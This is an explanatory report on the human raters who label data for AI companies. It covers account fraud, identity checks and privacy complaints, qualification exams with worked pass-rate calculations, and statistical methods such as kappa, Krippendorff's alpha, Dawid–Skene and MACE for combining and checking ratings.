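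Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and many have nothing to sell. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one seller $100 in two instalments and never got an account. The number of groups therefore shows that there is a market, but is a poor measure of how many sold accounts are used to produce ratings. One man who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he didn't know why. If he was telling the truth, one person had run dozens of accounts and Outlier had detected them.

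AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it also uses fraud detection and "real-time behavioral signals". An American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people.

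Some account sharing is informal rather than a criminal business. AlgorithmWatch notes that family members may take turns on one account, as they do in other online gig work. The result for the client can be similar, because what looks like one careful rater's record may average the work of both careful and careless relatives.

The damage this does depends on the task. A good mathematician in Nairobi may well do better work than the Canadian whose name is on the account, and the client would have no reason to complain about the data. But in ad rating for English (CA), an outsider could easily miss that the turkeys in the last section's example would arrive a month after Canadian Thanksgiving. In both cases, the client's unreleased material also reaches someone who may not have signed a confidentiality agreement.

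### What strict checks cost raters

Vendors have good reasons for strict identity checks. *Let's get real*, a guide for freelancers from the vendor Mindrift, argues that the checks give them fair access to projects, prevent fraud and protect their earnings. Honest raters lose work when someone with ten accounts takes the available tasks. Scale AI told Reuters that its tools also protect confidential project information and make sure payments are accurate.

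Every check rejects some honest people, and repeating it makes rejection more likely. Suppose a check wrongly fails one honest person in 200. An honest rater who takes it once has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, but one who takes it fifty times has a 22 percent chance of failing at least once if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because an old passport photograph or a poor camera causes the same problem every time. Fewer honest raters would then fail, but those who did would fail repeatedly.

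Reliable error rates for identity checks are hard to find. A petition to Scale AI's leaders, *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors*, alleges that Outlier closed the accounts of hundreds of legitimate contractors without warning or appeal and kept the money they had earned. The petitioners are a party to the dispute, and it is unclear from their figure how many closures followed an identity check. But when a vendor closes accounts without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it removed impostors or legitimate workers by mistake.

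Raters also have to hand over a lot of personal data. The Vienna privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sorts the grievances into advertising and analytics trackers, biometric checks, and unanswered requests for personal data. Part of the objection to the biometric checks is that workers had to repeat them without being told why, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Scale calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". No regulator had ruled on them by late October 2026.

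Scale says that contributors consent to its practices. But Popular AI points out that Scale's notice on screen monitoring gives the company's legitimate interests as the legal basis, and explicitly not consent. That basis requires weighing the company's interests against the worker's rights. Workers can refuse the monitoring, but then can't do paid sessions on the projects that require it. Scale may keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last contact with the company.

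Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, forbids platforms from using automated systems to establish a person's identity by comparing their biometric data with stored data on individuals in a database. The preamble indicates that platforms may still compare someone's face with data that the same person provided earlier, as long as other law allows it. A vendor may therefore be able to match a rater's selfie to their own passport photograph, but it is not allowed to compare the selfie with photographs of all its other raters to find a second account. It would have to look for duplicates by document number or payment details. The rule protects contractors as well as employees, and applies from the start of recruitment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law.

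Mercor confirmed a data breach in the spring of 2026, and about four terabytes of data were reportedly stolen, including videos of conversations between contractors and Mercor's AI, according to Alger (2026), in *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*. According to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's summary of a complaint against the company, about three terabytes allegedly consisted of video and identity-verification data, including interview recordings and government identity documents, and another 211 gigabytes held candidate records with contact details and Social Security numbers.

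ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026) traces the attack to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use. As of 23 April, Mercor had not disclosed how many people were affected. Bindley's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (2026) reports that contractors had filed at least seven class actions by then.

If the complaint correctly describes what the thieves took, the breach may make it easier to commit the fraud that identity checks are meant to prevent, since someone opening an account in another person's name needs that person's documents. Vendors could reduce this risk by storing less personal data. According to TELUS Digital's 2024 notice, the outside company that ran the check kept the biometric data, and the vendor's recruiters saw only the results. Under that arrangement, Ana's biometric data would still be stored,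 but there would be one fewer copy to steal.

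## Qualification exams

After a vendor has checked who Ana is, it gives her a qualification exam to find out whether she can rate a chatbot's answers.

TELUS International AI gives prospective ad raters a fairly standard open-book exam. Applicants receive the guidelines and learning materials and choose when to take the exam, but they must finish within a set time and reach a minimum score. The vendor requires no previous experience, so the exam is its main evidence of ability before hiring. Some vendors add a language test, while others rely on applicants' own assessment of their language skills.

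### What an exam can measure

A good rater knows the rules, can apply them to new cases, and stays careful for months. An exam measures some of these qualities much better than others.

Under Google's rating rules, a helpful result for an unlikely interpretation of a search gets Slightly Meets. An applicant may be able to state this rule but not apply it, because applying it requires recognising which interpretations are unlikely. For example, the rater has to realise that hardly anyone who types "hot dog" wants the film of that name, and no manual can list the unlikely meanings of every search. A careful rater will also still stop to think about this on the three hundredth task of the week.

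An open-book exam hardly tests memory, which is reasonable, since raters can also look things up at work. With a time limit, it tests whether applicants can find the right rule quickly. Whether it also tests skill depends on the questions. If the questions repeat examples from the guidelines, applicants can find the answers with a text search. New cases test skill much better, particularly if they resemble the tasks the rater will get later.

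Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ORCA*, needed people who could translate data-science code from one software library to another, and tested their knowledge and skill separately. Candidates who reached the threshold on a multiple-choice quiz about the libraries went on to a hands-on tutorial. They then had to translate sample tasks, write hidden tests for their own translations and explain their reasoning, and senior reviewers spot-checked the results. Someone who had memorised many commands might pass the quiz but fail the sample tasks.

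Exams are least useful for predicting whether a rater will stay careful over time. Applicants know that someone will mark every answer, they want the job, and the exam is usually over before they get bored. A good score therefore shows how well a person can rate when they are trying.

### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose an exam has 20 items and a pass mark of 16. Half the applicants are good raters who get 90 percent of such items right, and half are weaker raters who get 70 percent right. Suppose also that getting one item right doesn't change a rater's chance of getting the next one right.

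If a person answers each item correctly with probability p, the chance of exactly k correct answers is C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 20. The chance of passing is the sum of these chances for k from 16 to 20.

| Correct answers | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rater (90%) | 0.090 | 0.190 | 0.285 | 0.270 | 0.122 | 0.957 |
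| Weaker rater (70%) | 0.130 | 0.072 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.238 |

Out of 100 applicants, about 48 good raters and 12 weaker ones pass, so 80 percent of those who pass are good. The average accuracy of those who pass is 86 percent, compared with 80 percent for all applicants. That is a useful improvement, but one in five people hired still gets 30 percent of items wrong.

A free retake makes this worse. Nearly all the good raters pass the first time, so a second attempt mostly helps the others, whose chance of passing rises from 24 to 42 percent. The share of good raters among those who pass falls to about 70 percent with a second attempt and 64 percent with a third.

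Retaking the exam is different if people learn something between attempts. If training raises a weaker rater's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they have a 63 percent chance of passing the next exam, and the vendor gets a better rater.

The vendor can also change the pass mark or the number of items:

| Items | Pass mark | Good raters who pass | Weaker raters who pass | Good raters among those who pass |
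|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 38% | 71% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 24% | 80% |
| 20 | 17 | 87% | 11% | 89% |
| 20 | 18 | 68% | 4% | 95% |
| 40 | 32 | 98% | 11% | 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 99.9% | 2% | 98% |

Raising the pass mark from 16 to 18 keeps out nearly all the weaker raters, but it also rejects about a third of the good ones. To still end up with 48 good raters, the vendor would need about 141 applicants instead of 100. Finding that many is probably easy for English in the United States but may be impossible for a small locale.

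A longer exam avoids much of this loss. An exam with 40 items and a pass mark of 32 lets through the same share of weaker raters as one with 20 items and a pass mark of 17, but it rejects 2 percent of the good raters instead of 13 percent. However, somebody has to write and check twice as many items, and every applicant has to answer them.

The result also depends on who applies. If only 20 of the 100 applicants are good raters, the same 20-item exam with a pass mark of 16 lets through 19 good raters and 19 weaker ones, so half of the vendor's new raters are weak.

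Vendors lose information if they record only who passed. With equal numbers of good and weaker applicants, a person who scores exactly 16 has a 59 percent chance of being a weaker rater, while someone who scores 20 is almost certainly good. A vendor that kept the scores could first check the work of the people who barely passed.

Real applicants don't fall into two distinct groups, and items are rarely independent. If five of the 20 items depend on the rule about unlikely interpretations, an applicant who misread that rule may lose all five. The exam then works more like one with about 16 items.

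### Four exams and their results

Vendors rarely publish their pass rates, but researchers who recruit raters sometimes do.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries written by people with summaries from five AI models. They recruited raters on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each candidate read 20 source documents with six summaries of each, and scored every summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, for a total of 480 scores. To pass, candidates needed a correlation of at least 0.65 with an expert's scores on each of the four scales. Of the 787 people who tried, 167 (21 percent) passed.

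A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A candidate who scored every summary one point lower than the expert would get a correlation of 1 without matching a single score. Correlation is acceptable for comparing summaries with each other, but it would be a poor test for a job in which a 4 has to mean the same thing to everyone.

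Candidates also had to pass on all four scales. If the scales were independent, a 68 percent pass rate on each would produce an overall rate of 21 percent. They are surely not independent, since a careful reader is likely to do well on several, but the requirement must still have made the exam a good deal harder to pass than any single scale.

In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) studied how AI tutors can harm learning, for instance by giving students the whole solution. To qualify, crowdworkers had to read ten conversations between a student and a tutor, each labelled with a type of risk, and confirm or reject each label. Of the 33 who took the test, 24 passed: 8 of 11 in mathematics, 8 of 12 in physics and 8 of 10 in chemistry.

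The paper gives the pass mark as at least 80 percent in one place and more than 8 out of 10 in another. The difference matters in a test this short. A weaker rater from the example above would pass 38 percent of the time if the pass mark were 8 and 15 percent if it were 9. Someone who tossed a coin for each item would pass about 5 percent of the time with the lower mark and 1 percent with the higher.

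*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) set what looks like the strictest of these exams. The paper tests whether AI models can predict an accident, a fire or a violent protest from the early part of a video. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for small paid tasks, had to annotate 50 videos that experts had already labelled. They needed more than 98 percent agreement on whether each video showed a risk, and more than 90 percent on the timestamps and descriptions. Since 49 out of 50 is exactly 98 percent, they presumably had to get every risk label right. A worker who is right 98 percent of the time would have only a 36 percent chance of doing so. Seven workers passed, but the paper doesn't report how many tried.

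The risk labels seem to have been fairly easy to assign, though. Two undergraduates with three hours' training agreed with the experts on all 20 videos they were given. It was probably harder to say exactly when the first sign of danger appeared.

Meta's MENLO study of native-like answers required raters to score at least 80 percent on its exam and retrained those who scored lower.

| Study | Test | Requirement | Result |
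|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 documents with six summaries each | Correlation of 0.65 with an expert on four scales | 167 of 787 passed |
| Hazra and colleagues | 10 conversations | 8 or 9 correct | 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed |
| Luo and colleagues | 50 videos | More than 98% on labels, more than 90% on the rest | 7 passed, out of an unknown number |
| MENLO | Screening test | 80% | Retraining for those below |

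Pass rates depend partly on who takes the exam, so rates of 21 percent for the summaries and 73 percent for the tutors don't show that the first group of raters was better in the end, or that the first group of applicants was worse. Hazra and colleagues only tested people with a science or engineering degree and an approval rate of at least 98 percent on earlier Prolific tasks. Liu and colleagues asked for any undergraduate-level education and an approval rate of 85 percent, which left more of the screening to their exam. In the example with 20 items and a pass mark of 16, the same exam passes 60 percent of applicants if half of them are good and 38 percent if a fifth of them are.

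In the tutoring figures, exactly eight crowdworkers passed in each subject, the same number that Hazra and colleagues used. They may have kept recruiting until eight had passed, in which case the pass rate partly depends on when they stopped.

The pass marks are also hard to compare. Scoring 98 percent when judging whether a building is about to catch fire may take less skill than reaching a correlation of 0.65 when judging whether a summary of a long Chinese novel is informative. Even within the tutoring study, the 80 percent mark applied to different tests. Undergraduates had to pick out five flawed science questions from a set of ten, while crowdworkers had to judge types of risk.

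### How often researchers report screening and training

These studies are unusually open about their exams. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which described 2,667 tasks for human annotators. The papers reported where the annotators came from for 90 percent of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7 percent. That share rose from 12.9 percent in 2018–2021 to 21.0 percent in 2022–2025. A practice round, a calibration session or earlier experience with the software all counted as training.

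Measured against the number of crowdsourced tasks, reported screening of crowdworkers rose from about 52 percent in the earlier period (186 screened tasks against 358 crowdsourced ones) to 72 percent in the later one (341 against 476). If tasks that used a mixture of crowdworkers and other people are added to the crowdsourced ones, the rise is from 51 to 64 percent. Screening fell from 24.3 to 17.9 percent of all tasks because crowdsourcing itself fell from 47 to 25 percent, and tasks without crowdworkers need no such screening.

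Much of this screening did not involve an exam. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also counted a minimum approval rate on earlier jobs as screening. That rate shows that previous employers accepted a person's work, but not that the person can do the new task.

The figures are approximate because an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted them from the papers. On a sample that people had checked, it gave the right answer for 87.5 percent of tasks on both screening and training. The researchers chose papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which may favour authors who take annotation seriously. Some authors surely trained their annotators without saying so. Reporting was weaker in studies that used people to evaluate a model's output than in studies that built datasets, and the evaluation studies are closer to what chatbot raters do.

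### xAI's tests in September 2025

Companies can also test people who already have the job. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, had about 1,500 "AI tutors" on its data annotation team. It asked them to complete a series of tests on a Thursday and laid off at least 500 of them the next night, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reported that the layoff emails went out on 12 September and promised pay until the tutors' contracts ended on 30 November.

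xAI's stated reason was a change of strategy. It wanted fewer generalists and about ten times as many specialists, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). At a meeting on 15 September the team's new head, Diego Pasini, told the remaining workers that they could "breathe a sigh of relief". More dismissals followed, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. The company also said that it was giving annotators a 10 percent raise. The accounts of the layoffs all go back to Business Insider's reporting, so they don't confirm each other independently.

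The timing suggests that the tests helped decide who stayed, but how is unclear. xAI could have dismissed the people with the lowest scores, or used the tests to find generalists who knew enough medicine or finance to become specialists. It could also have decided on most of the dismissals before the tests. If xAI was looking for specialists, it could have dismissed an excellent generalist for not knowing any medicine, so the dismissal would not be evidence of bad ratings.

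xAI also had something that a vendor with new applicants lacks, namely the work these people had already done. For judging how well someone rates, a few months of checked ratings are far better evidence than a day of tests. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,500 tutors were right 90 percent of the time. An exam with 20 items and a pass mark of 16 would fail about 43 of them by bad luck. With new applicants a vendor may have to accept errors like these, but xAI could have looked at the tutors' records.

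### Who pays for the studying

Reading Google's 182 pages of guidelines once takes about six hours at two minutes a page. TELUS Digital pays search raters in the United States $14 an hour, so that time is worth about $85. TELUS International AI's advertisement doesn't mention pay for studying or taking the exam. If 40 out of 100 applicants fail the exam after studying for six hours each, those 40 have done a total of 240 hours of work for nothing.

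When studying is unpaid, vendors have little reason to keep it short. Doubling the length of an exam helps them choose better raters, and most of the extra burden falls on the applicants. Six hours of reading may put off people who wouldn't have read the guidelines carefully, which helps the vendor, but it may also put off good raters who can earn money elsewhere in that time.

Hazra and colleagues paid their doctoral annotators for the time they spent on calibration and discussion. A vendor could similarly use a short unpaid quiz to remove people who haven't read the guidelines, then pay the rest to take a longer test.

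### Answers that circulate

Applicants usually take these exams at home, and if everyone gets the same questions, people who have finished can share the answers with others. A weaker rater has a 24 percent chance of answering at least 16 of the 20 questions correctly. Knowing five of the answers beforehand raises that chance to 52 percent, and knowing eight raises it to 72 percent.

Hazra and colleagues took their test items from a separate pool that they left out of the finished benchmark, so nobody could learn the benchmark's contents from the test. A vendor can protect the exam itself by drawing a different set of questions for each applicant from a much larger pool. But writing that pool is expensive because somebody has to settle the right answer to every question. The sets also have to be about equally difficult, or some applicants will pass because they got easier questions.

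Even a secure exam is no protection against sold accounts, because the buyer may get the seller's exam result too.

### Answer keys that take sides

For many rating tasks, the exam's answer key is somebody's opinion. In the summarisation study, one expert wrote the key for each of the five datasets. One dataset had summaries of EU laws in 24 languages, and its expert could use translation tools. A native speaker could fail for disagreeing with this expert about whether a summary reads smoothly, even though the native speaker may well be right.

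Even experts may disagree about an answer and have to choose one. The three researchers who wrote the guidelines for RiskCueBench at first disagreed about whether a car slowly drifting toward the next lane becomes a danger when it first leaves the middle of its lane or when it gets close to another car. They decided that a risk begins when a reasonable observer could see that an accident had become more likely. The rule is sensible, but choosing the later moment doesn't show that an applicant is bad at watching videos.

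Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student who tells the tutor, "I'm bored, can we talk about something else?" Their scheme classes this as an irrelevant question, so a rater who labelled it a risk to the student's motivation would be wrong, though plenty of teachers would probably choose that label. The doctoral students who checked the labels often had trouble telling these two categories apart too. Almost 19 percent of the labels they marked as wrong or borderline involved the two categories.

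A few disputed items can keep out good raters. A rater who has a 90 percent chance of matching the key on each of the 20 items has a 96 percent chance of reaching 16. If the rater disagrees with the key on two items and is equally accurate on the other 18, that chance falls to 73 percent. The raters who pass instead are more likely to think like whoever wrote the key, so they will agree with each other more, whether or not the key is right.

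This matters less when the client has the right to decide. Google can define Slightly Meets however it likes, and it can't use ratings from an applicant who refuses to apply that definition. This matters more when the client wants to learn what people in Brazil find natural, because the exam may remove some of the people the client should listen to. A vendor can reduce the problem by excluding any exam item on which several experts still disagree after discussing it.

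### Whether exam scores predict later work

Exams are worth having despite these problems. They cost little compared with months of bad ratings, and they catch people before their work reaches the client. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no items has less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least 16 right. Exams also give people without degrees or contacts a chance to show what they can do. But all the calculations above assume that a person who gets 90 percent right in the exam will get about 90 percent right at work, and the studies described here offer little evidence for that.

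Liu and colleagues found good agreement among the raters who passed, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.70 and 0.84 depending on the dataset and scale. But they calculated it after removing raters whose scores had drifted too far from everyone else's during the work, so the exam, the removals, or both may have contributed to the agreement. The need for a second check suggests that passing the exam didn't guarantee good work.

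RiskCueBench is unclear about whose labels its experts checked. The main text reports that experts relabelled a random sample of videos and agreed with the crowdworkers' risk labels every time, but the appendix reports the same result for the two undergraduates, who never took the crowdworkers' exam. If the experts did check the crowdworkers' labels, the result would be encouraging, because it would mean that people who got a perfect score in the exam kept doing excellent work afterwards.

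Even a clear result of this kind would cover only the people who passed. Those who failed did no further work, so nobody knows how well they would have done it. Perhaps most of the 620 who failed the summarisation exam would have rated badly, or perhaps half of them would have been fine after a little feedback. Comparing high and low scorers among those who passed helps somewhat, but their scores are so close together that a real relationship is hard to see.

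A vendor could find out whether its exam predicts good work by hiring some of the people who narrowly failed, giving them the same tasks as everyone else and comparing the results after a month. Clients might object to paying for ratings from people who had failed, so the vendor would probably have to pay for the test itself. It would also need someone other than the expert who wrote the exam's answer key to write the answers for the later checks. Otherwise, people who shared that expert's mistakes would do well on both, and the exam would seem to predict good work when it had only predicted agreement with the expert.

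## Accuracy, agreement and legitimate disagreement

Most of the ads and answers that raters see at work have no answer key. A vendor can still check whether raters agree with each other and whether each rater rates the same item the same way twice, but neither check shows that the ratings are correct.

Accuracy is the share of ratings that match a trusted answer, such as one that several experts have settled on. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same rating. Consistency is how often a rater who unknowingly sees an item again repeats the earlier rating. Any of these can be high while another is low, as in these imaginary cases:

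| Case | Accuracy | Agreement | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters in Texas pass every Canadian ad that gives the American date for Thanksgiving | Low | High | High |
| A rater from a Mexican family and one from a Venezuelan family judge cake ads for the search "tortas" | No single trusted answer | Low | High |
| Two careful raters grade the same low-effort, automated page before and after Google's January 2025 rule about such pages | High | High | Low |

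High accuracy guarantees a minimum level of agreement. If two raters each label 90 of the same 100 ads correctly, they make 20 mistakes between them, so they agree on at least 80 ads. But high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing. On a yes-or-no question, two raters who are always wrong agree every time. Two raters who are each right 80 percent of the time will both be wrong 4 percent of the time, even if their errors are independent.

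### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 ads:

| | B: relevant | B: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| A: irrelevant | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

They agree on 88 ads, so their raw agreement is 0.88. But both call most ads relevant, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. They would both say "relevant" with probability 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828 and both say "irrelevant" with probability 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008, which makes 0.836 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

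κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

If the raters had instead agreed that 44 ads were relevant and 44 irrelevant, and split the other 12 evenly as before, raw agreement would still be 0.88 but kappa would be 0.76. Some researchers regard this dependence on the balance between categories as a defect. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate a kappa slightly below zero for two raters who are each 90 percent accurate, when 95 percent of the items belong to one category. Their calculation overstates the problem, because it uses 90 percent as the raters' agreement as well as their accuracy. If the errors are independent, the raters agree on 82 percent of items and kappa is about 0.25. The effect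 is still large, since the same two raters would get 0.64 on an evenly divided sample.

A kappa of 0.27 should still concern a client that wants to catch bad ads. The raters each called nine ads irrelevant but agreed on only three. Someone who called all 100 ads relevant without reading them would match rater A on 91 ads, more than rater B did, but would have a kappa of 0.

The estimate is also very imprecise. With only 100 ads, the 95 percent confidence interval for this kappa runs from about 0 to almost 0.6.

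Krippendorff's alpha, which Meta's researchers used in the MENLO study, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and paired at random. In the example, Dₒ is 0.12 and Dₑ is about 0.165, so alpha is also 0.27.

Kappa and alpha differ when raters use the labels at different rates. Suppose rater A calls 90 of 100 ads relevant, rater B calls 50 relevant, and they give the same label to 60. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rates and comes to 0.20. Alpha pools the two raters' labels, so the difference in strictness lowers the score, which comes to 0.05. Alpha is the better measure if a client needs "relevant" to mean the same thing from every rater.

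Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which suits a vendor whose raters each see different ads. On a five-point scale, it can give more weight to ratings that are further apart. One common version squares the difference, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to combine several ratings is to take the majority. If three raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8 that is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. With five raters it rises to 0.942.

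Using three raters instead of one therefore triples the cost and adds almost ten percentage points of accuracy, while two more raters add less than five. The gain is smaller when the raters are weak. If three raters are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading, the majority is right 35 percent of the time.

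A vote also gives every rater the same weight, although some are better than others and some lean in a known direction. A vendor with gold items, whose answers it already knows, could measure these differences directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without gold items. They worked with patient records, where several doctors may have taken a patient's history and nobody knows the true answer.

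### Dawid–Skene on 80 ads

Suppose Leo, Mia and Ruth rate 80 ads, of which 40 are actually relevant. Leo and Mia are lenient. They recognise every relevant ad, but each also rates half of the irrelevant ones as relevant. Ruth rates 90 percent of each kind correctly. The vendor knows none of this and sees only the first two columns of the table.

| Who called the ad relevant | Ads | Really relevant | Majority label | Dawid–Skene label |
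|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 37 | 36 | Relevant | Relevant |
| Leo and Mia | 13 | 4 | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Ruth and one of the others | 2 | 0 | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Only Leo or only Mia | 18 | 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Only Ruth | 1 | 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Nobody | 9 | 0 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The method goes through these steps:

1. Give every ad its majority label. That makes 52 ads relevant and 28 irrelevant.
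2. Treat those labels as true and work out each rater's error rates. Leo said "relevant" on 51 of the 52 relevant ads and on 9 of the 28 irrelevant ones, and so did Mia. Ruth said it on 39 of the 52 and 1 of the 28.
3. Use the error rates to work out how likely each ad is to be relevant. Take the 13 ads that only Ruth called irrelevant. The probability of an ad being relevant and getting these three ratings is 52/80 × 51/52 × 51/52 × 13/52 = 0.156. The probability of its being irrelevant and getting them is 28/80 × 9/28 × 9/28 × 27/28 = 0.035. The chance that such an ad is irrelevant is therefore 0.035 / (0.156 + 0.035), or 18 percent.
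4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, so that each of the 13 ads counts as 0.18 of an irrelevant ad. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The chance that Ruth is right about the 13 ads rises to 27 percent in the second round and 33 percent in the third. It passes 50 percent in the ninth round and eventually settles at 69 percent. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure". The final labels are right for 75 of the 80 ads (94 percent), compared with 72 for Ruth alone and 68 for the majority.

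The method can overrule Leo and Mia because they disagree with each other on 20 ads, and Ruth calls 18 of those irrelevant. This suggests that Leo and Mia each mark many irrelevant ads as relevant, so they must sometimes both make this mistake on the same ad.

The numbers in the table fit the method's assumptions exactly, which real ratings never do. The main assumption is that raters' errors are independent of each other once you account for whether an ad is really relevant. If Leo and Mia both passed ads because they had misread the same rule, their agreement could be counted as evidence that they were right. The method also needs most raters to be better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones if too many raters deliberately give wrong answers.

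In a test of the method, up to 25 crowdworkers chose the dictionary sense of a word in each sentence. The method gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as data collected the conventional way. However, the method estimates this confidence itself, so the estimate depends on the same assumptions as the labels.

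In a simulation, the raters' combined labels can be compared with the true labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, who missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms. With three raters per item, majority voting recovered 79 percent of the true labels and Dawid–Skene recovered 88 percent. In another simulation, with no adversarial raters and with errors that did not depend on the true label, Dawid–Skene's advantage was smaller, at 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

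### MACE and other models

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) proposed a simpler model to deal with raters who click through tasks for the money. In the model, a rater either copies the true label for an item or "spams", meaning they pick a label without regard to the truth. MACE estimates how often each rater spams and which labels they pick when they do.

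With only two labels, MACE can describe any better-than-chance rater as well as Dawid–Skene can. It would describe Leo as someone who copies the truth half the time and says "relevant" the rest of the time. The models differ when there are more labels. On Google's five Needs Met grades, Dawid–Skene estimates 20 numbers per rater and MACE only five. Dawid–Skene can therefore represent a careful rater who confuses Slightly Meets with Moderately Meets but never mistakes a useless page for a good one, while MACE has to treat that rater's mistakes as spam. But MACE needs fewer ratings per person, which matters when most raters have done only a few tasks. The original version of MACE also assumes that every label is equally common, which is a poor assumption when most ads are relevant.

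On real data, MACE improved only slightly on the accuracy of majority voting. Hovy and colleagues checked both methods against experts' labels on three language tasks. MACE got 93 percent right against 90 for majority voting on one task and 94 against 93 on another, and both got 99 on the third. MACE was more useful for finding good raters. Its best version's trust scores had a correlation of at least 0.90 with the raters' true accuracy on all three tasks, compared with 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13 for average kappa.

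Other models also include the difficulty of each item. In the simplest, the probability of a correct rating is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A rater with an ability of 1 is right 73 percent of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, and 27 percent of the time on one with a difficulty of 2. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested such models on six crowdsourced datasets with known answers. The models were more stable than most alternatives, but the best method depended on the dataset, so a vendor can't know which to choose without some trusted answers of its own.

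All these models keep every rater but give their ratings different weights. Many researchers instead remove the raters who disagree most. Hovy and colleagues warn that this always raises agreement, however good the removed ratings were. There is no natural point to stop removing raters until only one is left.

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, did something similar with MACE itself. Crowdworkers guessed from a tweet how long its author would stay in a city. The researchers dropped the worker with the lowest MACE score, recalculated alpha, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. The final average was 0.68, but the resulting labels matched those from a group of AI models on only 36 percent of tweets. At least one label must be wrong for each of the other 64 percent, so either the people or the models were wrong on at least 32 percent of all the tweets.

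### Errors that raters share

Voting removes errors only if the raters make different ones. Suppose each rater is still right 80 percent of the time, but on one ad in ten they all make the same mistake, and their other errors are independent.

| Raters | Majority right, all errors independent | Majority right, same mistake on 10% of ads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
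| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90.0% |

Adding more raters will not raise the majority's accuracy above 90 percent. Any two of these raters agree on 82 percent of ads, compared with 68 percent if all their errors were independent, so the vendor would see higher agreement even though the labels were worse.

The same limit applies to scores that a client averages. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the variance of the average error of k judges as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where σ² is one judge's variance and ρ is the correlation between judges. As k grows, this variance falls towards σ²ρ, not zero. If the judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve judges reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors average out, so the panel's scores look steadier but remain almost as biased as one judge's.

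*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared a majority vote of 15 AI models with the best single model on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best model 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

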